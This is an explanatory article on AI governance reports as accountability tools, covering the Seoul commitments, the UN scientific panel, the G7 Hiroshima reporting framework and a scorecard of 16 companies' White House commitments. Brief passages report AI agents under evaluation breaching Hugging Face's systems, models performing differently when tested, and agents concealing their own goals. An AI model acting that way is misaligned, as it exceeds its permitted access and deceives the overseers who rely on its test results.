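# Periodic public reports on AI governance as a means of accountability

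## What separates a report that holds someone to account from one that describes

AI governance is the body of laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Several organisations publish regular reports on it. Many of these are descriptive reports, which describe things like how capable AI systems have become or how many countries regulate them, without assessing whether any named actor met a commitment. A monitoring report compares what named actors did with what they promised or were legally required to do.

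Since 2023 governments and companies have produced many commitments and rules that reports can monitor. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. Nine more signed later, and researchers have since scored all 16. In October 2023 the G7 governments issued a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and companies now file their own reports on it. In May 2024, 16 organisations, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how a company will assess and limit severe risks from its models. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act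 of 2025 have since made part of this compulsory for developers of the most capable models.

### An actor, a forum and a possible consequence

Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration writing about the European Union, defined accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court or an audit office, or a single person such as a minister or a journalist. People often use "accountability" as loose praise for openness or good conduct, but Bovens wanted a narrower definition that could test whether a given official or agency answers to anybody. An arrangement fails this test if any part is missing, for instance if the actor is free to give whatever account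 it likes or addresses its explanation to nobody in particular.

Scholars have disagreed about the last element. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sided with those who also require the possibility of sanctions, because that possibility, even if never used, separates being held to account from merely providing information. He chose the wider word "consequences" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but still often secure redress, and because forums sometimes reward good conduct. Consequences can be informal, such as the discomfort of having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. The forum does not have to impose them itself. For example, an audit office exposes waste, parliament then presses the minister, and the minister presses the head of the agency. This matters for public reports because the people who write them seldom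 have any power over the actors they write about.

Transparency falls short of accountability under this definition, because publication gives a forum material to work with but does not oblige any particular body to read it or ask about it. Bovens called public reporting a first step towards accountability to society at large, but left open how far such arrangements amount to full accountability, since they often lack the possibility of judgment and sanction.

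In the simplest of the Seoul promises, 16 organisations undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next AI summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025. It is clear who promised what, and by when. In Bovens's terms, the actor is the company and the conduct is publishing or failing to publish. The obligation is voluntary, but Bovens accepted informal and even self-imposed obligations. The companies also agreed to explain publicly any change in their approach and to be open about how they carried out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society.

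The relation stops there, because the commitments name no body with the right to question a company that missed the date or to decide whether a thin document counted, and they attach no consequence to either. The companies did declare themselves "accountable" for safe development and deployment, but under that heading they promised to maintain internal governance frameworks and to assign roles and resources. A company that answers only to its own committees is both the actor giving the account and the forum judging it. The companies also agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models, so a company could keep that promise by explaining that none of them do.

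A body could complete the accountability relation with little extra work. On the day after the summit, it could go through the 16 names, ask the absentees for their reasons, publish a verdict on each framework, and send the result to a regulator, investor or large customer able to act on it.

### From publication to changed conduct

Even then, a company may not behave differently. For a publication to change what a company or government does, six things generally have to happen in order: the actor discloses facts, somebody checks them, somebody judges them against what the actor promised, a person or body with power over the actor takes notice, the actor responds, and its conduct changes. The process can stop at any of these steps.

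Disclosure often relies on actors to describe their own conduct, and they may report selectively. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body of 40 experts, found that even government specialists mainly receive the test data that AI developers choose to share. Reports can also present facts in a form that nobody can compare across companies or years.

Checking, or verification, means comparing a reported fact with evidence that the reporting actor does not control. How hard this is depends on the promise. An outsider could check whether a company had published a safety framework by February 2025 by looking for the document. But the Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. To check that, an outsider would need the company's test results and some record of the decision. The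 panel found that developers define such thresholds themselves, without standardised evaluation or external verification, and that they largely design the safety tests too. Even with the test results, an outsider could not be sure that the company had kept its promise, because AI models may recognise that they are being tested and perform differently.

Even when the facts are sound, someone must decide whether they amount to keeping the promise. For example, a two-page statement of principles might or might not count as a safety framework. Without a rubric, a written rule on what evidence earns what score, two assessors can reach different answers and the company can dismiss both. A body that depends on companies or governments for its data, money or members also has reasons to describe their conduct and leave the judgment to others.

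Report writers have little control over the next step, which is getting attention from someone with power. A legislature may be busy, or a regulator may lack the authority to act. Bovens described a "problem of many eyes," in which public institutions answer to several forums that apply different criteria and so tend to reach different judgments. AI companies are in a similar position, and a company rated on several scorecards can quote the most favorable one.

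An actor under no pressure to respond can ignore a report. A duty to respond publicly to the report's findings by a set date prevents silence, but a company or ministry can still meet it with a polite paragraph that says little. Even a real response may change only documents. For example, a company can rewrite its safety framework to score better while its engineers test models exactly as before. Where conduct does change, the cause may have been a new law, a competitor's move or an accident, so a change that follows a report is, on its own, weak evidence that the report worked.

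Sometimes an actor changes course before anyone with power has taken notice. Bovens pointed to school inspectors in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, who put their reports on individual schools online. There was little evidence that many parents acted on the reports by complaining or choosing another school, yet head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. This suggests that the prospect of readers can have some effect, but the evidence is slight because it concerns what head teachers felt, not how well they ran their schools. The inspectors were also public officials who could enter a classroom, while someone reporting on an AI company usually has no comparable right of access.

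### The UN scientific panel: description by design

The UN panel did not name companies in its findings about their testing. Its passage on thresholds refers to "leading frontier model developers", and readers must check the reference list to learn that the documents come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This restraint fits the mandate that governments gave the panel.

That mandate is in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), or resolution 79/325, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution created a panel of 40 members who serve for three years in their personal capacity. No more than two can come from any one country or employer, and none can be UN staff. They synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI in one annual report that is "policy-relevant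 but non-prescriptive", and can add shorter thematic briefs as they see fit. The Assembly can question the panel, whose co-chairs appear before the plenary up to twice a year to give updates and hear views. However, nothing in the resolution obliges a company or a government to explain its conduct to the panel.

The panel, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. It covers seven domains, including the science of AI, its economic effects, human rights and child safety. On governance, the panel counted over 40 types of instrument, including laws, standards, codes of ethics and voluntary commitments, and found that their real-world effectiveness is rarely measured. Some have no measurement tools, and others measure only inputs. The panel concluded that the evidence of what these instruments achieve "remains thin", and listed evaluating them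 as a possible subject for a future brief. These findings are useful groundwork for designing a monitoring report, but they don't identify which companies or governments have broken their commitments.

There is a serious case for building a panel this way. Its members include scientists from the United States, China, Russia and Iran, who could broadly agree on what the research shows, but it is hard to imagine them agreeing on a table of which governments had kept their promises. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, the United Kingdom told the Assembly that people would make wide use of the panel's reports only if they trusted its independence and rigour.

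Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that too much government involvement damages the credibility of the science, while complete isolation from governments can make the findings irrelevant to policy. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, governments help to frame the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, and a cycle takes six to seven years. The UN's AI panel has to report every year. In the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some way to guide the panel, which northern governments strongly opposed. As a result, the panel's findings need no approval from governments or the UN.

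The Assembly had other designs to choose from. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, recommended that a council of 40 member states approve the annual report. The council could amend the wording by a two-thirds majority, and any single state could add a footnote of dissent. They argued that governments would give more publicity and weight to a report they had endorsed. Their design would draw attention from people with power but somewhat reduce the experts' freedom of judgment. It would also have barred anyone with current ties to industry or government from the main expert committee.

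The Assembly settled for disclosure of conflicts of interest, but critics have still challenged the panel's independence. Oweke noted that four of the 40 members hold their main jobs at large US technology firms. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A panel that graded companies would presumably face more such disputes than this one, which mostly describes.

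Other critics objected to the neutrality itself. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argued that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train it, and that policies based on the report will repeat the omission. The objection has some force given how the panel handled the thresholds, although Salvaggio also credits the panel with one sentence that traces harm to design and deployment decisions. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* separately faulted the panel for dwelling on untested frameworks when instruments such as the EU's AI Act are already in operation.

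The body best placed to act as a forum is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting created by the same resolution. The panel presents its report there. The first meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. As the Assembly had specified, the meeting ended with a summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, rather than a text negotiated by governments. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of "emerging convergence" that the co-chairs observed. In one of them, human rights and the protection of children "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle". Unlike the Seoul promise, this has no date and no name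 attached, so no government can be shown to have broken it.

A summary of this kind has the advantage that no single government can veto it. But Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concluded that the process cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China, and that it is most likely to succeed at technical groundwork such as shared terminology, comparable risk classifications and compatible incident reporting. Monitoring reports would benefit from all three. The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, may produce something firmer. Its co-chairs are to hold consultations among governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, though these will serve only as an input to further talks.

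The panel's mandate allows it to examine a named company. In September 2026 it published a brief on how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel judged that those involved had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It also raised the more serious concern that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. The panel came close to a verdict on conduct, within months of the incident and in the week when world leaders gathered in New York. But resolution 79/325 did not require OpenAI to reply or assign anyone to request a reply.

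## The G7 Hiroshima framework: AI companies describe their own practice

In 2025 and again in 2026, OpenAI completed the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, a questionnaire on how organisations manage the risks of their AI systems. Anthropic, Microsoft and about 40 other organisations have also completed it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the answers. The G7 governments wanted the questionnaire as a way to monitor the code of conduct they issued for AI developers in 2023. Nobody has to take part, and the OECD does not check whether the answers are true.

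### The code of conduct and the questionnaire

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023. The code that came out of it has 11 actions, which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists in *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide for companies that are thinking of reporting. In shortened form, the code calls on developers to:

1. identify, assess and reduce risks throughout development, including before release
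2. find and fix vulnerabilities after release, and deal with incidents and misuse
3. publish what their systems can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate
4. share information and report incidents
5. adopt and disclose policies on governance and risk management
6. invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders
7. help users identify AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, where technically feasible
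8. prioritise research on reducing risks to society, safety and security
9. prioritise AI systems that address global problems such as climate change and disease
10. advance international technical standards, and adopt them where appropriate
11. control the data that goes into their systems, and protect personal data and intellectual property

None of these actions has a deadline or a threshold. An outsider could show that a company missed the Seoul deadline for a safety framework, but would struggle to show that it had failed to "prioritise" research.

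In March 2024 the G7 countries committed to finding ways to monitor how companies apply the code, and gave the job to the OECD. Fourteen of the seventeen organisations that advised on the design were companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, so companies that would be monitored had a large say in how the monitoring would work. The OECD opened the framework to submissions on 7 February 2025. The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven parts, each tied to particular actions in the code.

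| Part of the questionnaire | Questions | Actions in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
| Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| Organisational governance, incident management and transparency | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| Content authentication and provenance | 2 | 7, 10 |
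| Research and investment in safety | 4 | 1, 7, 8 |
| Advancing human and global interests | 4 | 9 |

Eighteen of the 39 questions begin as yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company trains relevant staff on its risk policies. Most of the others ask how the company does something. Companies choose how much to write and whether to describe the whole organisation or particular models. No question asks for a case in which the company fell short of the code, or for a comparison with the previous year.

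The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* sets out the rules for taking part. A company must attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff then check that the company is from an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. The OECD can ask for unpublished supporting information. It can also remove a company from its list of participants if the company gives inaccurate information, acts inconsistently with its own report or goes more than a year without a new one.

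In principle, these powers make the OECD a weak version of the forum that Bovens described, since it can question a company and impose a small consequence. However, someone would first have to discover that a report was inaccurate, and the OECD's staff do not check for inaccuracies. The OECD also tells readers that listing a company neither endorses it nor certifies that it complies with the code.

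### Who has reported

The OECD had published 19 reports by the start of May 2025 and 24 by late November. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 24 in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two research and advocacy organisations in Washington. Nine of the reporting organisations were Japanese and seven American. Eighteen had at least 250 employees, but the group also included a Korean preparatory school and three firms with fewer than ten staff. The reports ranged from 9 pages, by a small German consultancy, to 60, by Microsoft. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about models.

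A 25th report, from the Indian firm Infosys, appeared in December 2025. No more reports appeared until the OECD replaced the questionnaire with version 2.0 in May 2026. By the end of November 2026, the OECD's public list had grown to 60 reports from 44 organisations. Of the original 25 organisations, 16 had filed again, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The other 19 organisations were new, and ten of them were French, including RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. France held the G7 presidency that year. Most of the new organisations use AI or build applications on it, though Cohere, a Canadian company, develops language models.

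More than 12 months after their first report, nine organisations had not filed another, including Amazon, SoftBank and the Israeli developer AI21. One of the nine, TELUS Digital, belongs to a company that did file again. The OECD's rules call for a report at least every 12 months, but its announcement of the new version only invites companies to update their reports annually (OECD, 2026).

The day after version 2.0 launched, OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report on the new form, so outsiders can check whether they did. Six months later, fewer than half had a 2026 report listed. Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank were among those without one. The pledge had no deadline, though reports had to arrive by 1 September 2026 to count in the OECD's next analysis. These companies may still keep the pledge, but no one is responsible for asking them when they will. Meta,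 which helped design the questionnaire, has never filed a report, and neither has any company from China.

### One question and two answers

The part on risk includes a question about how a company tests a model before it moves beyond development, for example by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered it on 15 April 2025.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the company's use of both human and automated red-teaming. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside testers access to versions of the model for several months. The testers came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. The report also names outside bodies that had tested OpenAI's models, including the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes and the independent evaluators METR and Apollo. For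 details, it refers readers to the system cards OpenAI publishes on its models' abilities and safety tests.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question in one sentence, which directs readers to the "Internal and External Risk Assessments" section of the Transparency Hub on Anthropic's website. Anthropic answered most of the 39 questions this way.

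Readers learn from OpenAI's answer roughly how large one testing exercise was and whom to ask about some of the others. METR or Apollo could confirm or dispute what OpenAI wrote about them. But GPT-4o was almost a year old when OpenAI answered, and the answer does not show whether later models were tested on the same scale. It also omits the testers' findings and any result that would have led OpenAI to delay or cancel the launch. The code asks developers to identify and reduce risks before release. The answer is good evidence that OpenAI looked for risks in GPT-4o but much weaker evidence that it reduced them.

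The Anthropic report itself contains almost nothing about testing. It links to an Anthropic page instead, and under the OECD's rules a working link is enough for a question to count as answered. Anthropic may have described its tests fully elsewhere, so the omission doesn't show that it tested less than OpenAI, but readers have to leave the report to find out. Anthropic can also change the page at any time, so someone who follows the link in 2027 may not find what was there in 2025. This makes it hard to measure progress against a baseline.

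Both reports contain some firmer claims. Anthropic wrote that it publishes a system card or an addendum with each model release, which anyone can check by comparing its releases with its system cards. OpenAI wrote that an independent third party audits its security measures at least once a year. This is of little use to outsiders because the answer does not name the auditor or describe any findings. Bogen and colleagues recommended that companies state who carried out an audit, when, and what it found. A monitoring body could collect such claims from every report and test them the following year, but the framework does not assign this task to anyone.

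The reports as a whole have similar weaknesses. Bogen and colleagues found that most organisations did not clearly separate practices already in place from pilots and plans. Companies described their red-teaming but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show how well it worked. About a third of the reports relied heavily on links. The reviewers also noticed that some leading model developers gave less detail than smaller firms and pointed to their own published documents instead, even though the leading developers face the most scrutiny and have the most staff to write answers. The reviewers attributed part of the problem to the questions. A company asked whether it has privacy policies can truthfully say yes without describing them.

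### What companies gained, and who reads the reports

The clearest reported benefit is internal. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 participants, seven Japanese companies and four American ones. Most interviewees had drafted the reports. Many valued preparing the answers because it often led departments to coordinate and helped build shared understanding and accountability across teams. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, which summarizes its study of the first 20 reports, also mentions better communication between technical, legal and executive teams.

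This is plausible, and it would be a real gain for a company whose risk management existed only in scattered documents, but the evidence is thin. The Tokyo researchers' interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes each, and eight participants, including Anthropic, did not give one. The people who did were describing the value of their own work. Bogen and colleagues asked more directly, in a survey, whether filing a report had helped change an organisation's policies, but they describe the internal benefits in general terms and do not give a count of the answers. Neither study identifies a test that a company added or a release that it delayed because of the framework.

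Companies wrote their reports for different audiences. Ema and colleagues identified five: international bodies, national policymakers, business customers and partners, the general public, and the company's own employees. A report for a customer's engineers needs technical detail that most of the public could not follow. Some companies wanted to influence future regulation, and others hoped to win contracts. These different purposes help explain why one company wrote about 10 pages and another about 60.

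Much less is known about who reads the reports. Several interviewees in the Tokyo study felt that people outside their companies, and even colleagues, did not yet understand what the framework was for. One thought companies would take it much more seriously if investors did. Of the 110 people who answered the survey by Bogen and colleagues, about half had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. True awareness is probably lower, because the researchers recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, where people interested in AI governance were more likely to see the invitation.

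The OECD, at least, reads these reports. In its September 2025 study, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, Perset and Fialho Esposito compared the first 20 by theme. They found, for example, that most organisations tell users when AI is involved, while only some larger firms were trying out watermarks and similar tools. Policymakers can use such findings to see which parts of the code the industry has hardly begun to apply. But the study only describes what companies reported about themselves, and does not judge whether any of them has followed the code.

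### Participation against comparability

The main defence of the loose format is that the scheme is voluntary, so companies must be willing to take part. Open questions let a telephone company, a school and a developer of frontier models complete the same form, and companies do not have to reveal trade secrets. A broad definition of "advanced AI systems" also let companies write about new technology, such as AI agents, without waiting for the questions to be revised. Business at OECD, which represents companies in the OECD's work, welcomed a common format that organisations use at their own discretion in its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025). Its support suggests that companies might have resisted a stricter form more.

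An article on the OECD's website, *From “black box AI” to operational AI transparency*, adds that voluntary schemes can adapt to new technology more easily than law. It cites the bodies that coordinate the internet, whose voluntary frameworks gradually became the accepted reference. Equipment that ignores an internet standard often fails to connect, so its maker soon finds out. The comparison is weaker for AI reporting, because no such failure occurs when a company describes its safety testing too generously.

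Flexibility also had costs for participation itself, according to both outside studies. Interviewees told Ema and colleagues that they could not tell what some questions were after, how much detail to give, or whether to answer as a developer or as a user of AI. Bogen and colleagues heard that the time needed to settle such matters could put companies off, especially small ones. They also pointed out that a company with unusually good practices gains little from reporting if readers cannot see that it is better than its competitors. Their own recommendations included minimum expectations for some answers and a mixture of structured and open questions. (Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, are donors to Brookings, and one of the review's ten authors had moved to Amazon by the time it came out. Brookings states that donations did not influence the findings.)

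The OECD has since moved in this direction. Its pilot survey, *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), mixed multiple-choice and open questions, but the version it launched in 2025 relied almost entirely on free text. Version 2.0 brings back multiple choice, with space for explanation, and asks different questions of model developers, application developers and users of AI. More organisations reported in the half-year after this change than in the whole first cycle. This is some evidence against the fear that more uniform questions would drive companies away. It does not prove that structure attracts them, because the OECD and the French government were also recruiting hard and the new form is easier to fill in.

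Multiple-choice questions should make companies' answers easier to tabulate, much as the Paris Agreement's common tables let readers compare countries' emissions. But the format doesn't help verify the answers. Two companies with very different practices may tick the same box, and the OECD still publishes both answers without checking them.

Companies have objected much more firmly to scoring than to structure. At a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, Ema and colleagues showed participants criteria and a sample ranking of the reports, and some objected strongly. Slides from the University of Tokyo's EMA Lab (2025) record that interviewees wanted the framework to stay "voluntary and non-evaluative". According to the OECD's summary, participants argued that a ranking could penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part. Ema and colleagues largely accepted this, and proposed that companies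 get credit for being open and that audits take place outside the framework.

The companies that made these objections are the ones a ranking would expose, but the point about honesty is sound. Suppose one company admits it has no process for reporting incidents, while another with an equally poor record writes two confident pages about its "incident response culture". An assessor with only the two reports will probably give the second company the higher score. Over time, companies would learn to write like the second one. This happens because nobody has checked the reports. An assessor who could compare them with outside evidence could mark down the second company and reward the first for its candor.

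The risk that scoring would drive companies away is harder to assess, because the OECD has never tried it. Nine of the first 25 organisations let their reports lapse even without scoring, so a table of harsh scores might well lead more to leave. This would matter most if the few developers of the most capable models left, because their reports bear on the most severe risks. It would matter much less if the only firms to leave were those that use AI for routine tasks such as sorting invoices. Companies cannot prevent scoring by persuading the OECD not to do it, because their reports are public and anyone with a rubric can grade them.

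## Scoring 16 companies on their promises to the White House

Four researchers from Brown, Harvard and Stanford scored 16 companies on eight voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. Their paper, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), used only what the companies had published about themselves. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief could use to run the model. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

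The White House had created no mechanism for monitoring the commitments, and no company had to answer the researchers' findings.

### From eight promises to 30 yes-or-no questions

The commitments take up three pages and do not define what a company must do to keep them. One sentence, for example, commits companies "generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children. Wang and colleagues used each commitment's own wording to split it into two to seven indicators, and wrote criteria for the evidence that would earn each point.

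| Commitment, in short | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team models, internally and with outside experts | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Label or watermark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can do, their limits and their risks | 7 | 64% |
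| Research risks to society and protect privacy and children | 4 | 55% |
| Apply AI to major social problems and educate the public | 3 | 35% |

The researchers collected each company's main documents, such as technical reports, safety frameworks and blog posts. They then ran a query on Perplexity, an AI search engine, for every pairing of company and indicator, and reviewed the pages it returned. They ignored news reports, leaks and outside analyses, as well as anything published after 31 December 2024. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1. (For Google they chose Gemini 1.0, although Google had released Gemini 1.5 by then.)

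Two researchers independently gave every company a one or a zero on every indicator, with a source and a quotation to support each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The paper calls this agreement substantial, but statisticians would usually call it moderate after correcting for chance. About half of the final scores were ones, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The corrected figure is roughly 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The team also refined its criteria as it scored, partly in response to these disagreements. This is a reasonable way to build a first rubric, but companies could not have known the standard in advance.

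Because the promises were vague, the researchers had to decide how strictly to score each one. A company could earn the point for protecting children by working with an organisation that combats child sexual abuse material. Meta earned it this way, even though the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. They were much stricter about the promise to help citizens understand AI, requiring a sustained programme that covered the technology's nature, capabilities, limitations and impact. No company passed. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a $2 million fund for AI education, but OpenAI got no credit for it because the fund's description mentioned only capabilities. The White House text would also have allowed a stricter test for child protection and a looser one for public education.

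### One commitment from text to score

The commitment on model weights shows how the method worked. It covers "proprietary and unreleased" weights and yields three indicators.

| What companies promised | What earned the point | Who earned it |
|---|---|---|
| To keep weights in an appropriately secure environment | Security controls for the weights specifically, beyond general cybersecurity | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
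| To establish a robust programme for detecting insider threats | Such a programme for the company's models or AI services | Anthropic |
| To limit access to staff whose jobs require it | Limits on access to the weights, and not only to data or code | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

Anthropic earned the first point by describing measures to protect weights, such as requiring two people to approve access. It earned the second because its safety framework mentions a programme on insider risk. The framework also discusses tools for managing access, but does not say that they restrict access to weights, so Anthropic missed the third point and scored 67%.

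Other companies came close. Meta had said it intended to detect insider threats but gave no evidence that it had started. Cohere limited access to its cloud infrastructure to employees who needed it, but the researchers decided that infrastructure was not the same as weights. Yet the reason they gave for passing Google was that it limits access to necessary staff, and they did not mention weights. Another assessor might have failed Google or passed Cohere. Readers can spot such cases because Wang and colleagues published their reasoning for all 480 scores.

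Five companies earned 8 of the 48 available points, hence the average of 17%. That average counts Palantir, a data analytics company, as a zero. But the paper's detailed tables give Palantir all three points by default because, to the researchers' knowledge, it does not develop frontier models. That raises the total to 11 points and the average to 23%. Wang and colleagues use both figures without reconciling them.

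The 17% is the average share of this promise that the 16 signatories had publicly documented, so it suits a government asking whether the commitment produced evidence across the industry. It describes no single company well, since most scored zero and none scored 17%. The five companies that documented anything earned 8 of their 15 possible points, or 53%, which is a better measure of how fully companies reported if they reported at all. The 23% is the average if a company with no frontier models to protect counts as having kept its promise.

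### What a zero means

These figures don't measure how safe the weights are, because a company got a zero if the researchers found no relevant document or found one that did not prove enough. A zero could mean that the company had broken its promise, had kept it without publishing the evidence, or had published evidence that the researchers missed. Salesforce scored zero for internal red-teaming despite running 19 exercises, because its public account did not show that they covered misuse, risks to society and national security.

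The researchers found no proof that any of the 11 companies had left its model weights unprotected. The companies would have received the same scores if they all had strong security but did not disclose it. The passing scores are also uncertain, because Wang and colleagues judged the companies' own descriptions against a rubric without verifying them.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from the commitment on public reporting, companies never promised to publish this information. They still score a lack of public evidence as failure, arguing that it is fair to expect such evidence from companies that made their commitments publicly and have spoken in favour of transparency. They also argue that the rule treats companies alike, since each controls what it publishes and therefore its own score.

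The rule gives companies a reason to disclose, an advantage over the G7 questionnaire, which doesn't penalize vague answers. But it can also mislead readers. A newspaper could easily report the 17% as a finding that most AI companies leave their models open to theft. A scorecard could avoid this by using three categories: documented, contradicted by evidence, and no public evidence. Most of the 11 companies would fall into the third, which would make the result more accurate, though less striking.

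Assessors can also ask companies for the missing evidence. In December 2024 the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, wrote to Amazon's press office about the company's progress on the White House commitments and a separate accord on elections. It gave Amazon about four weeks to send a statement before it published its analysis. Earlier that year, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* had asked the first seven signatories similar questions, and six replied. Their answers were still self-reports, but companies have less excuse for staying silent once they have been asked directly.

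Companies may have good reasons to stay silent about security. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about how a company guards its weights could help thieves, but argue that because at least one company met each of the three indicators, others could probably disclose more without harm. This is convincing for the modest disclosures that the rubric rewards, since neither a thief nor the public learns much from the fact that Anthropic has an insider-risk programme. Someone who wanted to know whether the programme works would have to inspect, in confidence, details that Anthropic should not publish.

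### Promises that did not fit the company

The researchers scored missing evidence as zero but usually gave full marks where a promise did not apply. Eight of the 16 companies had flagship models that produced no audio or images, and each received all four points for watermarking, as many as Apple scored in total. Half of Palantir's 14 points came from promises that did not apply to it. Without the automatic points for watermarking and for Palantir's model weights, the average across all companies would fall from 53% to about 50%. The automatic points also make the ranking less reliable, because Apple, whose models generate images, had to earn points that Nvidia received by default.

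The scoring of rewards for reporting flaws had the opposite effect. Companies promised either to set up a reward scheme for their AI systems or to include those systems in an existing one, but the researchers scored the two options as separate indicators. Google scored only 50%, although it had met the promise by extending its existing scheme to generative AI. Eight of the 16 companies had documented at least one of the two options, a better result than the 34% average suggests.

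The overall score weights every indicator equally, so public reporting, which has seven indicators, counts three and a half times as much as rewards for reporting flaws, which has two. If each commitment counted equally instead, the average would be 49% and Microsoft would overtake Google for third place. Small differences between companies therefore mean little, but the gap between OpenAI, with 25 points, and Apple, with 4, is far too large to result from the choice of weights.

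Apple signed in July 2024, five months before the cutoff, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this put it at a disadvantage. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September 2023 group averaged 45%, but they do not think timing explains this gap, since both groups had more than 15 months. They suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, against 41% for everyone else. Part of that gap comes from the rubric, because forum membership was enough to earn two of the 30 points.

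A further objection is that the promises may not have covered the models that were scored. The July 2023 text applied to models more powerful than any then available, and the September version to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. A company that had released nothing stronger since signing could argue that it had no relevant model to report on. The researchers scored its flagship anyway, reasoning that both versions focused on companies' leading models. That is a sensible reading of the commitments' purpose, though a company could reasonably dispute it.

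### What the researchers recommended

Wang and colleagues drew three recommendations from these difficulties. Commitments should state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They should fit each company's role, as the White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse did by giving Meta and Microsoft different obligations. And they should let the public verify what companies did, for example through a report six months after signing that lists the actions taken on each promise.

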